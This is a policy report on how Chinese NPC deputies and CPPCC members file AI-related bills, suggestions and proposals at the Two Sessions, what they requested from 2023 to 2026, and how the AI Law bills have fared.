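# How Chinese AI scientists and executives use the Two Sessions to propose AI rules

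## What are the Two Sessions, and what can a scientist with a seat submit?

The Two Sessions (两会, *lianghui*) are the concurrent meetings that two Chinese political bodies hold in Beijing each March. The two bodies are the National People's Congress (NPC), which is the national legislature, and the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), which advises but cannot make law. Officials fill many of the seats in both, but professors and company founders also hold seats, and since 2023 some of them have used the meetings to ask for rules on artificial intelligence.

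On paper, the NPC is China's most powerful institution. It can amend the Constitution, fill the top state offices and approve the budget. According to the *FAQs* of NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, the NPC began its current term with 2,977 deputies and meets for only about ten days a year. For the rest of the year, its work falls to the NPC Standing Committee, whose roughly 170 members it elects. The Standing Committee usually meets near the end of every even-numbered month and passes the vast majority of the country's laws. So a deputy who wants a new law is, in practice, asking the Standing Committee to take it up. Ten special committees of deputies, each responsible for particular fields, draft some laws and review the bills that deputies file.

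The full NPC has never voted down an item on its agenda, and NPC Observer accepts "rubber stamp" as a fair description. In March 2025 the deputies amended the statute on their own rights and duties by 2,881 votes to 3, according to the voting record in NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Delegates*. But one bill failed to win a majority in the Standing Committee, which also quietly shelved four others, most recently in 2017.

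The CPPCC is smaller than the NPC. It had 2,125 members in March 2026, of whom 2,059 attended the closing meeting, according to *News in China*, a digest from the Indian research group ORCA. CPPCC members also attend the NPC's session without a vote and discuss the same government reports.

### How people get seats, and who sets the agenda

Ordinary voters don't directly choose either group. They elect deputies only to the lowest tiers of people's congresses. Deputies to each higher congress are elected by the congresses below it, so provincial congresses elect most NPC deputies. Communist Party organs vet the candidates first. More than a third of NPC deputies are Party or government officials.

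The CPPCC's outgoing National Committee chooses the members of the next one without an election. Under the *Charter of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), an English version of the 2018 text, its leaders review the list of candidates, and its standing committee then settles the list "through consultation". The Party's United Front Work Department, which manages relations with groups outside the Party, has at least a veto over the names. Terms in both bodies last five years, and the current ones end in March 2028.

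Party control extends to the agenda. In *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation*, Wan (2026), the director of the NPC's library, writes that the "centralized and unified leadership" of the Party's Central Committee applies at every stage of lawmaking. The Central Committee's regulations on political consultation, *中国共产党政治协商工作条例* (2022), use nearly the same words for consultation, including consultation through the CPPCC. The CPPCC also guides its members by softer means, briefing them on matters of official concern and circulating a list of suggested topics for their proposals, according to its annual report, *关于政协十四届四次会议提案审查情况的报告* (People's Daily, 2026).

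NPC Observer still regards the submissions as a way for deputies to pass citizens' preferences to policymakers on politically nonsensitive issues. A proposal for mandatory tests of AI models falls well within that limit, but a request to put AI regulation outside the Party's control presumably would not.

### Why scientists and founders have seats

Deputies to the National People's Congress serve part-time and keep their ordinary jobs under the law on deputies, which Wei (2025) sets out alongside its earlier text in *Law on the Delegates to the National People's Congress*. When the two roles conflict, they must put their duties as deputies first. Employers must release them for official activities, count the time as normal attendance and keep paying their wages. A laboratory director or chief executive can therefore serve for five years without resigning.

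People often receive a CPPCC seat because of their profession. The charter divides members into sectors of society and requires each member to be representative of a sector and to have the "necessary social influence". It also directs the organisation to use members' expertise in fields including science and technology. Intellectuals and private businesspeople both belong to what the Party calls the united front, its alliance with groups outside its ranks. Seating a well-known AI founder gives the Party a source of technical advice and ties a prominent businessperson to the system.

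Founders can ask the state for measures that would help their own companies, which is an obvious weakness of the arrangement. The law on deputies forbids them to use their office for disguised commercial activity or private gain, and the CPPCC's charter bars members from pursuing interests for themselves or people close to them. Neither rule stops an executive from recommending a policy that would benefit a whole industry, including the executive's own firm.

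Several of the best-known AI figures sit in the CPPCC. Yu, in *Two Sessions on AI*, a survey of the March 2024 meetings for the newsletter ChinaTalk, identifies three of them:

- Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet-security company Qihoo 360
- Qi Xiangdong, chairman of Qi An Xin, another security company
- Zhang Yunquan, a researcher at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences

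Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is also a CPPCC member. Liu Qingfeng, founder and chairman of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, and Lei Jun, founder and chief executive of the electronics maker Xiaomi, belong to the NPC. Yu covers both men's submissions but doesn't say which body the men belong to. The survey also includes less familiar CPPCC members from the industry, such as Cao Peng of the online retailer JD.com and Zhou Yuan, founder of the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

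Some of the Chinese scholars whom foreign readers most associate with AI risk are harder to place. It is unconfirmed whether any of these four holds a national seat in the current term:

- Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University
- Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, now at Tsinghua
- Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of public policy

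These four may still have seats even though they are absent from Yu's survey, which covers only people whose AI submissions made news in a single year. Being prominent on AI risk does not show that someone has a seat, and a speech by one of the four should not be read as a submission to the Two Sessions.

### The three kinds of submission

NPC deputies can submit two types of document, and CPPCC members can submit one. English-language reporting often calls all three "proposals", and the official translation of the NPC's rules also uses that word for what this report calls a "suggestion". The type determines who has to read the document and who has to answer it.

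| | Bill (议案) | Suggestion (建议) | CPPCC proposal (提案) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | A group of NPC deputies, or a whole delegation | Any NPC deputy | Any CPPCC member; also member parties, mass organisations and the CPPCC's own groups and committees |
| Signatures | At least 30, unless a delegation files it | One | One |
| Addressed to | The NPC itself, including its Standing Committee | Usually a government agency | Party or state bodies, through the CPPCC |
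| Reply owed | No deadline for a direct answer; a special committee must consult the sponsors and report to the Standing Committee | An answer within three months, or six at the latest | A reply, whether or not the recipient adopts the idea |

The rules of procedure of the National People's Congress (2021) set the threshold of 30 deputies for filing a bill. Deputies attend in delegations, mostly one for each province, so a deputy can seek the other 29 signatures within their own delegation or try to persuade the delegation to file the bill as a body. State organs such as the State Council, China's cabinet, can also file bills, and theirs are the ones that reach a vote.

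A bill must fall within the NPC's powers and contain a subject, the grounds for it and a plan, but it need not include a draft law. NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) reports that 51.8% of deputies' bills included legislative text in 2021, the last year with data. The rest presumably met only the legal minimum by stating what a law should achieve and why.

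The rules for suggestions are looser. A deputy can file one at any time of year to recommend a policy, criticise an agency or ask for legislation. The Standing Committee's office forwards it to the responsible body. If the deputy objects to that body's answer, the same body or a higher one must reconsider the matter.

A separate set of national rules, which the CPPCC revised in 2025, governs CPPCC proposals. Members can file proposals individually or jointly, according to the CPPCC National Committee's English site. *99.9% handled* (2025), an explainer by the state broadcaster CGTN, says that every proposal must receive a reply but gives no deadline.

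Provincial rules give more detail. The CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024) drew on a version of the national rules that has since been revised, so it is only a guide to the national system. In Guizhou, a proposal must deal with one matter and offer analysis and specific recommendations. Members can file at any time of year. The committee rejects proposals that promote a particular product, amount to academic discussion or are too vague to act on. The agency responsible must reply in writing by 31 October and give reasons if it does not adopt the idea.

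CPPCC members submit far more proposals than NPC deputies submit bills. Deputies filed an average of 465 bills a year between 2013 and 2022, by NPC Observer's count, and about 98% of them concerned legislation. The CPPCC received 5,865 proposals by its deadline in March 2026, according to People's Daily. A single member's AI proposal therefore competes with thousands of others, on subjects from pensions to farmland.

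Outsiders can read few of the original documents. Deputies' bills are not public. The CPPCC published extracts from more than 2,000 proposals in 2025, and agencies post some of their replies to suggestions online. For most AI submissions, the only public record is what the author told Chinese journalists, and authors have an incentive to make their ideas sound impressive.

### One request, three routes

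Suppose a computer scientist wants every developer of a large AI model to pass a safety test before releasing it.

As an NPC deputy acting alone, she would file a suggestion, which needs no other signatures. It might ask the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that wrote most of the country's early AI rules, to make the test a condition of release. The agency must reply within six months at the latest, but it doesn't have to adopt her proposal and could satisfy the rule with a letter describing its existing work.

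She could file a bill with 29 other deputies, but they would have to change the request, because a bill is a proposal for the legislature to act. They might ask for a national AI Law with an article that makes testing compulsory, or for an amendment to an existing law, rather than a testing standard from the CAC. They could attach the article's wording or just describe what it should do. Deputies filed a bill for an AI Law in 2023, citing safety, ethics and privacy among their reasons. Such a bill is more ambitious than a suggestion, because a statute binds every agency and outranks the CAC's own rules. It is also slower, and a special committee and the agencies it consults would read it first.

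As a CPPCC member, she could file neither. She would instead write a CPPCC proposal, alone or with co-signers, which could recommend the CAC standard, the AI Law or some other measure. Extra signatures might make the proposal more influential but would not turn it into a bill. If the national rules match Guizhou's on this point, she would have to put her other ideas, such as subsidies for computing power, in separate proposals. If she also ran a company that sold model testing, she could not use the proposal to advertise its product, but she could still recommend that the state buy more testing in general.

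### One word for safety and security

If the scientist's request were translated into English, the translator would have to choose between "safety" and "security", because the everyday Chinese word for what she wants to test, 安全 (*anquan*), means both. English-language writing on AI tends to use "safety" for harm from the system itself, including a system that its developers cannot control, and "security" for attackers, theft and threats to the state.

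Translating a term as "security" rather than "safety" can hide what a proposal is about. Zhou Hongyi's 2024 proposal, as Yu reports it, divided the risks of general AI into three kinds, translated as technical security, content security and human security. The first covers networks, data and what a model generates, and the second covers misuse. The third covers very capable AI and doubts about whether people can control it, which most English-speaking researchers would call a safety problem. Qi Xiangdong used the same vocabulary that year for cyberattacks and military threats, where "security" is plainly the right translation.

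A call for 安全 tests could therefore mean checks for hackable software, banned content or a model that resists control. These would need different tests and perhaps different regulators. Readers can tell which one the author means only from context, and if the submission is unpublished, that context may be just a few lines in a press interview.

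## What have AI scientists and executives asked for?

Most of the original texts are unpublished, so this section relies on press coverage of them. Bills are a partial exception, because the NPC's special committees summarise them in year-end reports. *January 2024*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, used those summaries to describe the 2023 bill for an AI Law (Changhao, 2024). But the best-known AI figures have mostly filed suggestions and CPPCC proposals, which those reports do not cover.

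The coverage is patchy. Reporters favour famous founders and can describe only a small fraction of what members file. The CPPCC accepted 5,005 proposals for handling in March 2026, according to People's Daily. Many articles appear before the session opens and report what someone plans to submit. Interviewees also mix formal requests with general opinions.

Later summaries may also contain mistakes. *What's Next After the Two Sessions for AI in China* (Xu and Castro, 2024) lists among that year's proposals Zhou Hongyi's idea of pairing big technology companies with research institutes, as Microsoft had paired with OpenAI. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'* had covered the same idea in 2023. Zhou may have repeated the proposal, or Xu and Castro may have confused the two years. Two people named Zeng Yi are also easy to confuse. The CPPCC member in South China Morning Post's *'Two sessions'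 2024* (2024) heads China Electronics Corporation, while the other is an AI ethics researcher.

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI submissions by topic either, so any statement about which requests are common or rare is a judgement based on press coverage.

### Requests for help building AI

Most of the scientists and executives whose proposals appeared in the press wanted the state to help develop AI. The most ambitious request came in March 2023 from Zhu Songchun, a CPPCC member who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He proposed that China treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, as a new "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era state programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite.

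Zhu compared AGI's influence within information technology to that of the atomic bomb and expected it to disrupt military affairs, industry and social governance. According to ChinaTalk, he wanted national planning for clusters of research, industry and investment funds under domestic control. He said many Chinese experts had thought AGI was out of reach six months earlier, before ChatGPT appeared. ChinaTalk's account of the proposal mentions no safeguards.

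In 2023, Liu Qingfeng, the iFlytek chairman and NPC deputy, suggested a public computing platform and a national data platform for large models. In 2024 he made a broader request for a national AGI plan, covering basic research on algorithms, computing infrastructure, domestic open-source platforms and data. He also included special research projects on the ethics of AGI. Liu estimated that iFlytek's model could match OpenAI's GPT-4 within six months, but he expected the gap to exceed a year once GPT-5 came out. He thought China could close it in one or two years with enough coordinated effort.

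Premier Li Qiang had just announced the "AI+ Initiative", a policy of spreading AI through the economy. Yu found that by then most deputies and members, unlike Liu, talked about industrial applications and treated AGI as a distant goal. Zhou Hongyi, for instance, argued that models with just over 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were large enough for some specialised fields, according to Lv (2024) in *Xiaomi’s Lei Jun, Other Tech Bosses Submit AI Proposals*.

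Zhang Yunquan, the CPPCC member from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also invoked "Two Bombs, One Satellite" in 2024, but his concern was that Chinese companies were spreading scarce computing power across hundreds of competing models. He wanted the state to pool it and assemble teams to build "sovereign" models, which would run on China's own infrastructure and data. The government already had a scheme for moving computing work to western regions, but Zhang said it mainly served ordinary data centres and would do little for training large models.

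Other development requests were more modest:

| Year | Author | Post and body | Request | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kou Gang | Finance and economics professor; CPPCC member | A national network linking computing centres, and state money for datasets | ChinaTalk |
| 2024 | Yu Xiaohui | Head of a state-backed telecoms research academy; CPPCC member | A single national market for computing services | South China Morning Post |
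| 2024 | Cao Peng | Chair of JD.com's technology committee; CPPCC member | Encouragement for companies to use Chinese-made AI chips | Yu |
| 2024 | Zhou Yuan | Founder of Zhihu; CPPCC member | Standards for labelling data, a data-trading system and more open public data | Yu |
| 2024 | Lei Jun | Founder of Xiaomi; NPC deputy | AI classes in compulsory schooling and more AI degrees | Lv |

By 2026, attention had shifted from training models to running them. Lv and Zhu report in *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power* that Zhou Hongyi asked that year for computing clusters and Chinese chips dedicated to inference, the work a model does each time someone uses it. Proposals about AGI continued, though. He Han, a CPPCC member who chairs the company Tianyu Digital Technology, wanted long-term state funding for AI designs other than the transformer, the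 architecture behind most large language models. In *为AI预设“安全护栏”非常有必要*, a set of interviews for China Electronics News, he told Lu (2026) that Chinese developers relied too heavily on foreign open-source foundations.

AI proposals at the Two Sessions seem to focus mainly on development. *AI Safety in China #12*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes many of the 2024 session's AI proposals as focused on development and several as dealing with information security or cybersecurity. Xu and Castro sorted that year's proposals into four groups, only one of which was about safety.

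### Security, from model standards to "hacker agents"

Zhou Hongyi's 2024 proposal is the clearest request for AI safety measures in the coverage. He divided the risks into technical, content and human security, and argued that developers should build security into large models instead of adding it afterwards. He also wanted the state to develop standards for evaluating the models' security.

China had finalised one such standard on 29 February 2024, days before the session. According to Concordia AI, the standard's tests for providers of generative AI included checking at least 4,000 samples of their training data, at least 96% of which had to comply. It mostly targeted banned content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A standard for what Zhou called human security would have to test something different, such as whether a very capable model stays under its operators' control.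 The published accounts of his proposal don't cover what he would test or what should happen to a model that fails.

Two other executives suggested more general oversight that year. Zhou Yuan proposed reviewing how developers collect and process training data, and assessing each large model's risks and social impact. Lou Xiangping, who headed China Mobile's branch in Henan province, proposed holding AI service providers accountable for mishaps.

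Qi Xiangdong, the CPPCC member who chairs the security company Qi An Xin, has repeatedly warned about cyberattacks. In 2023 he said that ChatGPT could make skilled hackers better and turn people who cannot code into hackers. In 2024 he asked the state to support companies that combine AI and security. He wanted joint research programmes, more training for specialists and policies to spread "AI + Security" products across industries. He also suggested special funds, discounted loans and research support for the companies, citing the state's help for electric vehicles as the model.

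By 2026 Qi was calling for "safety guardrails". He told Lu that developers should protect an AI application throughout its life, that companies needed clear red lines and tighter controls on what a system may access, and that defenders should use AI against AI. In 2023 he had been less enthusiastic about using AI against AI and preferred teams of people and machines. He also described how attackers might take over a robot by poisoning its data, exploiting its software or hijacking its signals at close range.

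Two others joined Qi in warning about AI-enabled hacking that year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Zhou Hongyi described "hacker agents", AI systems that carry out attacks, leaving human defenders to face machines. Zong Qiang, an NPC deputy from the state-owned operator China Telecom, said that AI-written malicious code and live voice deepfakes were pushing the success rate of fraud close to 100%. Concordia AI's summary gives no evidence for that figure, which is hard to believe of fraud in general. Qi gave the most extreme warning, that AI with "superhuman" abilities and broad permissions could escape human control. All three recommended using more AI in cyber defence, and Zong also wanted a dedicated law.

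Miao Wei, a former minister of industry and information technology who sits on the CPPCC's standing committee, called for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. He also wanted several government departments to share an emergency system for AI security incidents and to rehearse it regularly. Such a system could help with incidents caused by criminals, software faults or models acting on their own, although Concordia AI's summary doesn't specify which of these Miao had in mind. He made these recommendations in a long People's Daily article, and it is unclear whether he also filed them as a CPPCC proposal.

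### Deepfakes and the choice of law

In 2025 the most prominent request for regulation was about impersonation. Swindlers had used AI-generated images of the actor Jin Dong, a CPPCC member, to defraud his fans. *AI in spotlight at China's "two sessions"* (Yao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) describes a suggestion that Lei Jun filed on the abuse of face swapping and voice cloning. He wanted a dedicated law, more self-discipline from the industry and public education.

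Li Dongsheng, an NPC deputy who runs the electronics company TCL, planned a smaller measure that would have content platforms make users label deepfake videos and audio when posting them. China already required labels on AI-generated content by March 2026, when The World of Chinese's *Two Sessions Proposals You Shouldn’t Miss in 2026* (2026) reported calls to go further. NPC deputy Liu Xiaojing wanted permanent watermarks so that regulators could trace a file's source and creators could protect their rights.

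Members disagreed about how the state should regulate AI more broadly. Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025) describes the plans of two CPPCC members. Li Jinghong, a Tsinghua professor, planned to propose an AI Promotion Law in 2025. The plan covered job protection and copyright, but Li's main concern was that public unease about self-driving taxis, unemployment and misuse was holding the technology back. Lü Hongbing, a partner at the law firm Grandall, thought lawmaking was too slow for AI. He planned to recommend administrative regulations, which the government can issue without waiting for the legislature, on the matters that most concerned the public.

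Zhang Yi, a CPPCC member and partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, took a position between them in 2024. He wanted an AI law soon, with stricter rules for riskier algorithms, but warned that heavy-handed legislation could hold back the industry. Cao (2025) reported in *Guardrails needed for AI growth* that Zhang argued for legislation again in 2025, citing discriminatory algorithms, privacy violations and weak data security. Groups of NPC deputies filed bills for an AI Law in both 2023 and 2024.

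### Paying for lost jobs

Ma Yide, an NPC deputy and law dean at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, made one of the most detailed requests in 2026. He proposed applying the idea of environmental impact assessment to employment. A company planning to replace workers with AI on a large scale would first assess the effect on jobs and then monitor it. If a project destroyed more jobs than it created, the company would have to help pay to retrain workers and place them in new jobs.

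China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* (2026) reports that Ma also wanted the state to recognise "technology-driven unemployment" as a category, extend unemployment benefits for workers in it and pay their living costs while they retrained. Companies that gained from AI would share the cost through either adjusted social insurance contributions or a special fund.

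The scheme depends on knowing which job losses AI has caused, which is harder than measuring a factory's pollution. A company could describe cuts caused by AI as ordinary restructuring. Ma also worried about employers hiring fewer beginners, in a year when 12.7 million students would graduate. An insurance office could not easily check whether AI was the reason a graduate had not been hired.

Yao Jinbo, an NPC deputy and chief executive of the classified-advertising company 58.com, proposed tracking employment instead. He wanted labour departments to build monitoring systems with universities, research institutes and recruitment platforms.

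### Few requests about loss of human control

In this coverage, only Zhou in 2024 and Qi in 2026 clearly raised the possibility that people could lose control of AI. Guo Yufeng, a CPPCC member from the chipmaker Phytium, raised a related issue in 2026 when he asked for legal limits on the behaviour of AI agents. But he listed the lack of such limits as a legal gap alongside liability for self-driving cars and copyright in AI-generated content.

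Neither Zhou nor Qi is reported to have asked for limits on model capabilities or for a power to stop a model's development. Zhou mainly proposed evaluation standards, and in the same proposal he called the development of large models a contest of national destiny. Qi mainly proposed stronger cyber defence. Some of these measures would also help with controlling AI systems, because an agent with fewer permissions can do less damage, whether a hacker has hijacked it or it is pursuing a goal its developers never intended. But a defence designed to keep outsiders out may not stop a system that already has legitimate access.

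Official bodies were more explicit about loss of control. In January 2025 the standards committee TC260 published a draft plan that included future standards on it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In September 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the same risk. Political taboo is therefore a poor explanation for why so few submissions address it. More likely, members follow the government's economic priorities, and reporters prefer subjects their readers already know, such as fraud and jobs. The scholars who worry most about the risk may also lack seats.

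### Requests that would help their authors

Executives often ask for things their own companies sell or need. Zhou wanted government bodies and state-owned enterprises to work with companies that have "AI + security" capabilities. His own company, Qihoo 360, fits that description, and Yu calls the request perhaps self-serving. Zhou made a similar request in 2026, recommending support for enterprises with both security and AI capabilities and the use of their products in critical infrastructure, according to China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026).

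Qi's 2024 request for funds and cheap loans would have helped Qi An Xin in the same way. When he called for guardrails in a 2026 interview, he also promoted his company's defences for robots and a platform that he said was more than 95% accurate in judging threats. Three months later he told a security conference that AI security was a "golden" area for growth. According to Huanqiu's *BCS 2026* (2026), he complained there that cybersecurity gets less than 2% of IT budgets in China, compared with more than 15% in US civilian federal agencies, and urged Chinese organisations to spend more.

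Requests to support AI development show the same pattern. Liu wanted state backing for large models, which iFlytek builds. Cao offered JD.com's use of Chinese chips as an example for others. Zhou Yuan asked for a better market in Chinese-language data, and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, presumably has a lot of it. Yao's monitoring system would give recruitment platforms an official role. Scientists have interests too, since a national AGI programme would be an obvious source of money for Zhu's institute.

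In their defence, the people who run security companies see attacks that officials and professors do not. Qi told Du (2025), in *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures*, that he always investigated on the front lines before making a suggestion, and his company had detected many attacks on the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that year. His warning about amateur hackers came about three months after ChatGPT's release. A rule that barred people with a stake in the outcome from speaking would have excluded him and most of the CPPCC's technical knowledge of the subject.

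That is a good reason to take Zhou's account of the threat seriously, but a weaker reason to accept his remedy. Someone can know how attackers use AI without knowing whether subsidies for security companies would work better than, for example, making developers liable for flaws in their software. His evaluation standards are easier to defend than his request for partnerships, because any competent laboratory could run the tests without Qihoo 360.

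Not every request fits the pattern. Ma, who runs a law school, proposed a scheme that would put new costs on companies that use AI. Lei's suggestion on deepfakes had no obvious commercial benefit for Xiaomi, although other companies would probably have borne most of the burden.

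## What happens to a submission, and what became of the AI Law bills?

Officials begin shaping deputies' submissions weeks before the NPC opens. Under the Standing Committee's 2026 plan for deputies' work, deputies were to spend about a week in January or February on inspection tours and receive briefings on the economy, the budget and the draft five-year plan. Government bodies were also to explain their work to deputies before the session. In March, the Standing Committee and the bodies that elect the deputies were to check submissions on political, legal and quality grounds. The plan also provided for an AI tool that deputies can use to "self-check" their submissions.

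*May 2025*, another issue of NPC Observer's newsletter (Changhao, 2025), traces these arrangements to 2020. Agencies tell deputies what they are working on and what they did with earlier submissions, and recommend topics for new ones. Since 2023, the NPC's 35 delegations seem to have played a larger role in vetting submissions. Changhao infers that the delegations stop some early because they are politically unsuitable, repeat another submission or don't fit an agency's priorities.

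Deputies now file far fewer bills than the earlier average of 465 a year: 271 in 2023, 298 in 2024 and 269 in 2025. The Secretariat had received 226 by noon on 8 March 2026, according to *Motions prioritize emerging industries* (Cao, 2026). The number is usually lowest in the first session of a term and then recovers, but it has hardly recovered this term. Changhao thinks the Standing Committee has deliberately limited the number, and the committee's 2025 plan did put the quality of submissions ahead of their quantity. The timing of the fall in bills fits the delegations' larger role better than the agency briefings, which began three years before it.

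The number of bills has fallen, but the number of suggestions has risen over several terms, and deputies filed 9,160 at the 2025 session. Changhao guesses that suggestions are harder to monitor because deputies rarely look for co-signers, so fewer people see the text before it is submitted. Some deputies may also have turned intended bills into suggestions, though a couple of hundred of these would barely change a total of about 9,000.

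A deputy who wants AI rules can therefore probably get a suggestion through more easily than a bill. Outsiders cannot tell whether the vetting has ever stopped an AI submission. The list of bills that the Standing Committee published in April 2025 covers only those that deputies filed.

### From the Secretariat to a year-end report

The Secretariat, a temporary body with professional staff, reads the bills and advises the Presidium, which runs the session. It nearly always advises that no bill needs to go on the agenda. In 2024, NPC Observer found one exception in 45 years, a 1993 bill from the Guangdong delegation about preparing for the handover of Hong Kong. Officials fix the agenda well in advance, and a former Standing Committee official wrote that new bills could introduce "uncertain and uncontrollable factors". Many bills also contain no legal text for deputies to vote on.

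The Presidium then sends each bill to a special committee. Bills for an AI Law go to the Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee (the science committee). Each committee spends four to six months asking the relevant ministries and Party bodies for their opinions and speaking to the sponsors. In October or December it reports to the Standing Committee, summarising each bill and the replies and recommending what to do.

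The recommendation depends heavily on whether the state was already working on the law. If the Standing Committee passed a law on the subject that year, the special committee usually writes that the drafters studied the bill and used some of it. If a draft is under review, the committee promises that the drafters will do so. If the law is already in a legislative plan, it asks the drafters to hurry. If the law is worthwhile but not in a plan, it recommends adding it to one "in due course". If the committee thinks a law is premature or unwise, it may point to existing rules or ask for better enforcement of them.

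Ministries rarely refuse a proposal outright. When deputies asked for a Data Resource Law in 2025, the National Data Administration answered that existing policies already dealt with the problems, but promised to study whether a law was feasible. The special committee agreed. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao) reports this exchange, along with the response to a bill on the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft). Regulators supported that bill "in principle" but said no country yet had mature experience to draw on. A promise of further study, without a drafter or a place in a legislative plan, usually means no law is coming soon.

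In March 2026 the Standing Committee's chairman said in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026) that 27 of the legislative items covered by the previous year's bills had passed or gone forward for review, and 50 more were in annual or five-year plans. These totals show little about what the deputies achieved, since Changhao found that more than 60% of the 2025 bills concerned projects already in the plans.

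### What it means to have "addressed" a suggestion

Suggestions don't need a committee report. NPC officials merge those with the same content, redirect any that don't belong in the system, and hand the rest to agencies at a meeting in March. The 2026 calendar then lists training for the agencies in May, a meeting in August to press them for answers, and a review in November.

In 2025 officials distributed the session's 9,160 suggestions to 211 organisations. By November the organisations had "fully addressed" all of them, according to China Daily's *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (2025). Here "addressed" means that an organisation dealt with the suggestion on schedule and replied to the deputy, whether or not it did what the deputy asked.

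Zhao gave a separate figure for results, which also covers 150 suggestions filed between sessions. Agencies had resolved 75.4% of the issues raised or scheduled them "for resolution over time". They had apparently done neither for the rest. Because the figure combines finished work with plans, it doesn't show how many issues had been resolved.

A few suggestions get closer attention. In 2025 the Council of Chairpersons, which leads the Standing Committee, picked 23 suggestions, about one in 400, as priorities. Twenty organisations took the lead in handling them, and special committees supervised the work.

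The CPPCC reviews its members' proposals itself. In March 2026 it merged 451 proposals with others and reclassified 409 as "opinions and suggestions", according to People's Daily. About 7% of the texts therefore no longer counted as proposals. Acceptance at this stage means only that the CPPCC will pass the text on for an answer.

One local government's published answer to a proposal on AI gives an idea of what official approval can mean. Hu Zhenquan, a deputy in the congress of Shanghai's Putuo district, two levels below the NPC, suggested making the district a model for AI and security, with a public platform for AI agents, a regional centre for AI safety governance and more training of specialists. The answer, the Putuo District Science and Technology Commission's *对区十七届人大八次会议第034号代表建议的答复* (2026), is labelled "resolved and adopted".

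The commission wrote that it had made the agent platform a priority for the district's cybersecurity industry in 2026. It said it would favour "AI + security" in its industrial policy, encourage companies and universities to set up joint laboratories, support start-up projects and combine existing platforms. Its first step on safety governance was to have local cybersecurity companies work on the technology.

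Most of this supports an industry that already had its own park in the district. The commission agreed with Hu and included the ideas in its programme, which is a real result for a local deputy. But the measures it described for agents would not require any developer to test one. A ministry answering an NPC deputy would have wider powers, though it could also count a suggestion as adopted because of work it was already doing.

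### Four years of AI Law bills

The 2023 bill for an AI Law proposed protection of human rights, rules on AI ethics, a regulatory framework and more international cooperation. The science committee replied that State Council agencies had done preliminary research, particularly on privacy and on who should pay when AI causes harm. It promised to study the main issues itself and press the agencies to draft faster. It said the law could then enter an annual legislative plan "when the conditions are ripe".

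In 2024, deputy Fang Yan and others filed a bill with a different emphasis, seeking stronger protection of state secrets and measures against espionage that uses AI. The committee replied that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading work on the AI law and had produced a "framework draft", which was the most specific news about the law so far. It again promised to press for speed. Changhao (2025), in *February 2025*, reports the draft's existence but none of its contents, so it could be anything from an outline to a nearly complete text.

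Deputies asked for the law again in 2025. Changhao left the request out of that year's survey of bills because the committee had given no meaningful update. The drafters may have stalled or may have had nothing they wanted to disclose, but the lack of reported progress a year after news of a framework draft is discouraging.

AI came up again in March 2026, when Guo Zhenhua, who headed the Secretariat's group on bills, told reporters that deputies wanted laws on AI, the digital economy, the low-altitude economy and national laboratories. The science committee reports in October in some years and December in others, so its answer to the 2026 requests may not come until December.

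These bills share a title but have different aims. A law focused on privacy and ethics would be very different from one focused on secrets and espionage, and a deputy could support either without wanting safety tests for advanced models.

### Lawyers have been more visible than scientists

These accounts name only one lead sponsor of an AI Law bill, Fang, who is a lawyer. In the CPPCC, Zhang Yi and Lü Hongbing are also lawyers, but Li Jinghong, who planned to propose an AI Promotion Law, is a Tsinghua professor.

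Legal scholars have done much of the drafting outside government. By 2024 they had circulated at least two drafts, a "scholars' draft" of an AI Law and a second version of an "AI Model Law". That year a Beihang University journal brought together contributors from several law schools and research institutes to discuss what a law should contain. Its editors wrote that most academics now favoured faster legislation but disagreed about the law's aims, structure and detailed rules.

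Some of the best-known AI scientists and founders, such as Zhou Hongyi and Zhu Songchun, are CPPCC members and could not have signed a bill, but Liu Qingfeng and Lei Jun could have. The list published in 2025 gives each bill's lead sponsor but only the number of co-sponsors, so readers can't tell from it whether any AI scientist signed one. On the available evidence, lawyers have led the request for an AI Law, and it is unknown how much scientists have supported it.

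### The AI Law in the official plans

The government's own plans once looked more promising than the answers to deputies. In June 2023 the State Council listed a draft AI Law among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee. The Standing Committee's five-year legislative plan, published that September, listed "healthy development of AI" only as a research project, the category for laws that are not yet ready. The annual plan for 2024 listed AI as a backup project, which the Standing Committee could take up if a draft was ready.

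AI was still a backup project two years later. The Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan lists 15 drafts for continued review and 19 for a first review, but neither group includes an AI Law. AI appears at the end of a third list, beside online violence and support for agriculture. The responsible bodies are to press ahead with research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule a review "as circumstances allow".

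Officials were similarly noncommittal in 2026. In March, the Standing Committee promised to "strengthen research on legislation" in AI, according to CGTN (2026), using much the same wording as in 2025. Three days later, Justice Minister He Rong said that the government would accelerate such research, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). In the same remarks, the minister promised regulations on airspace management within the year but gave no date for AI legislation.

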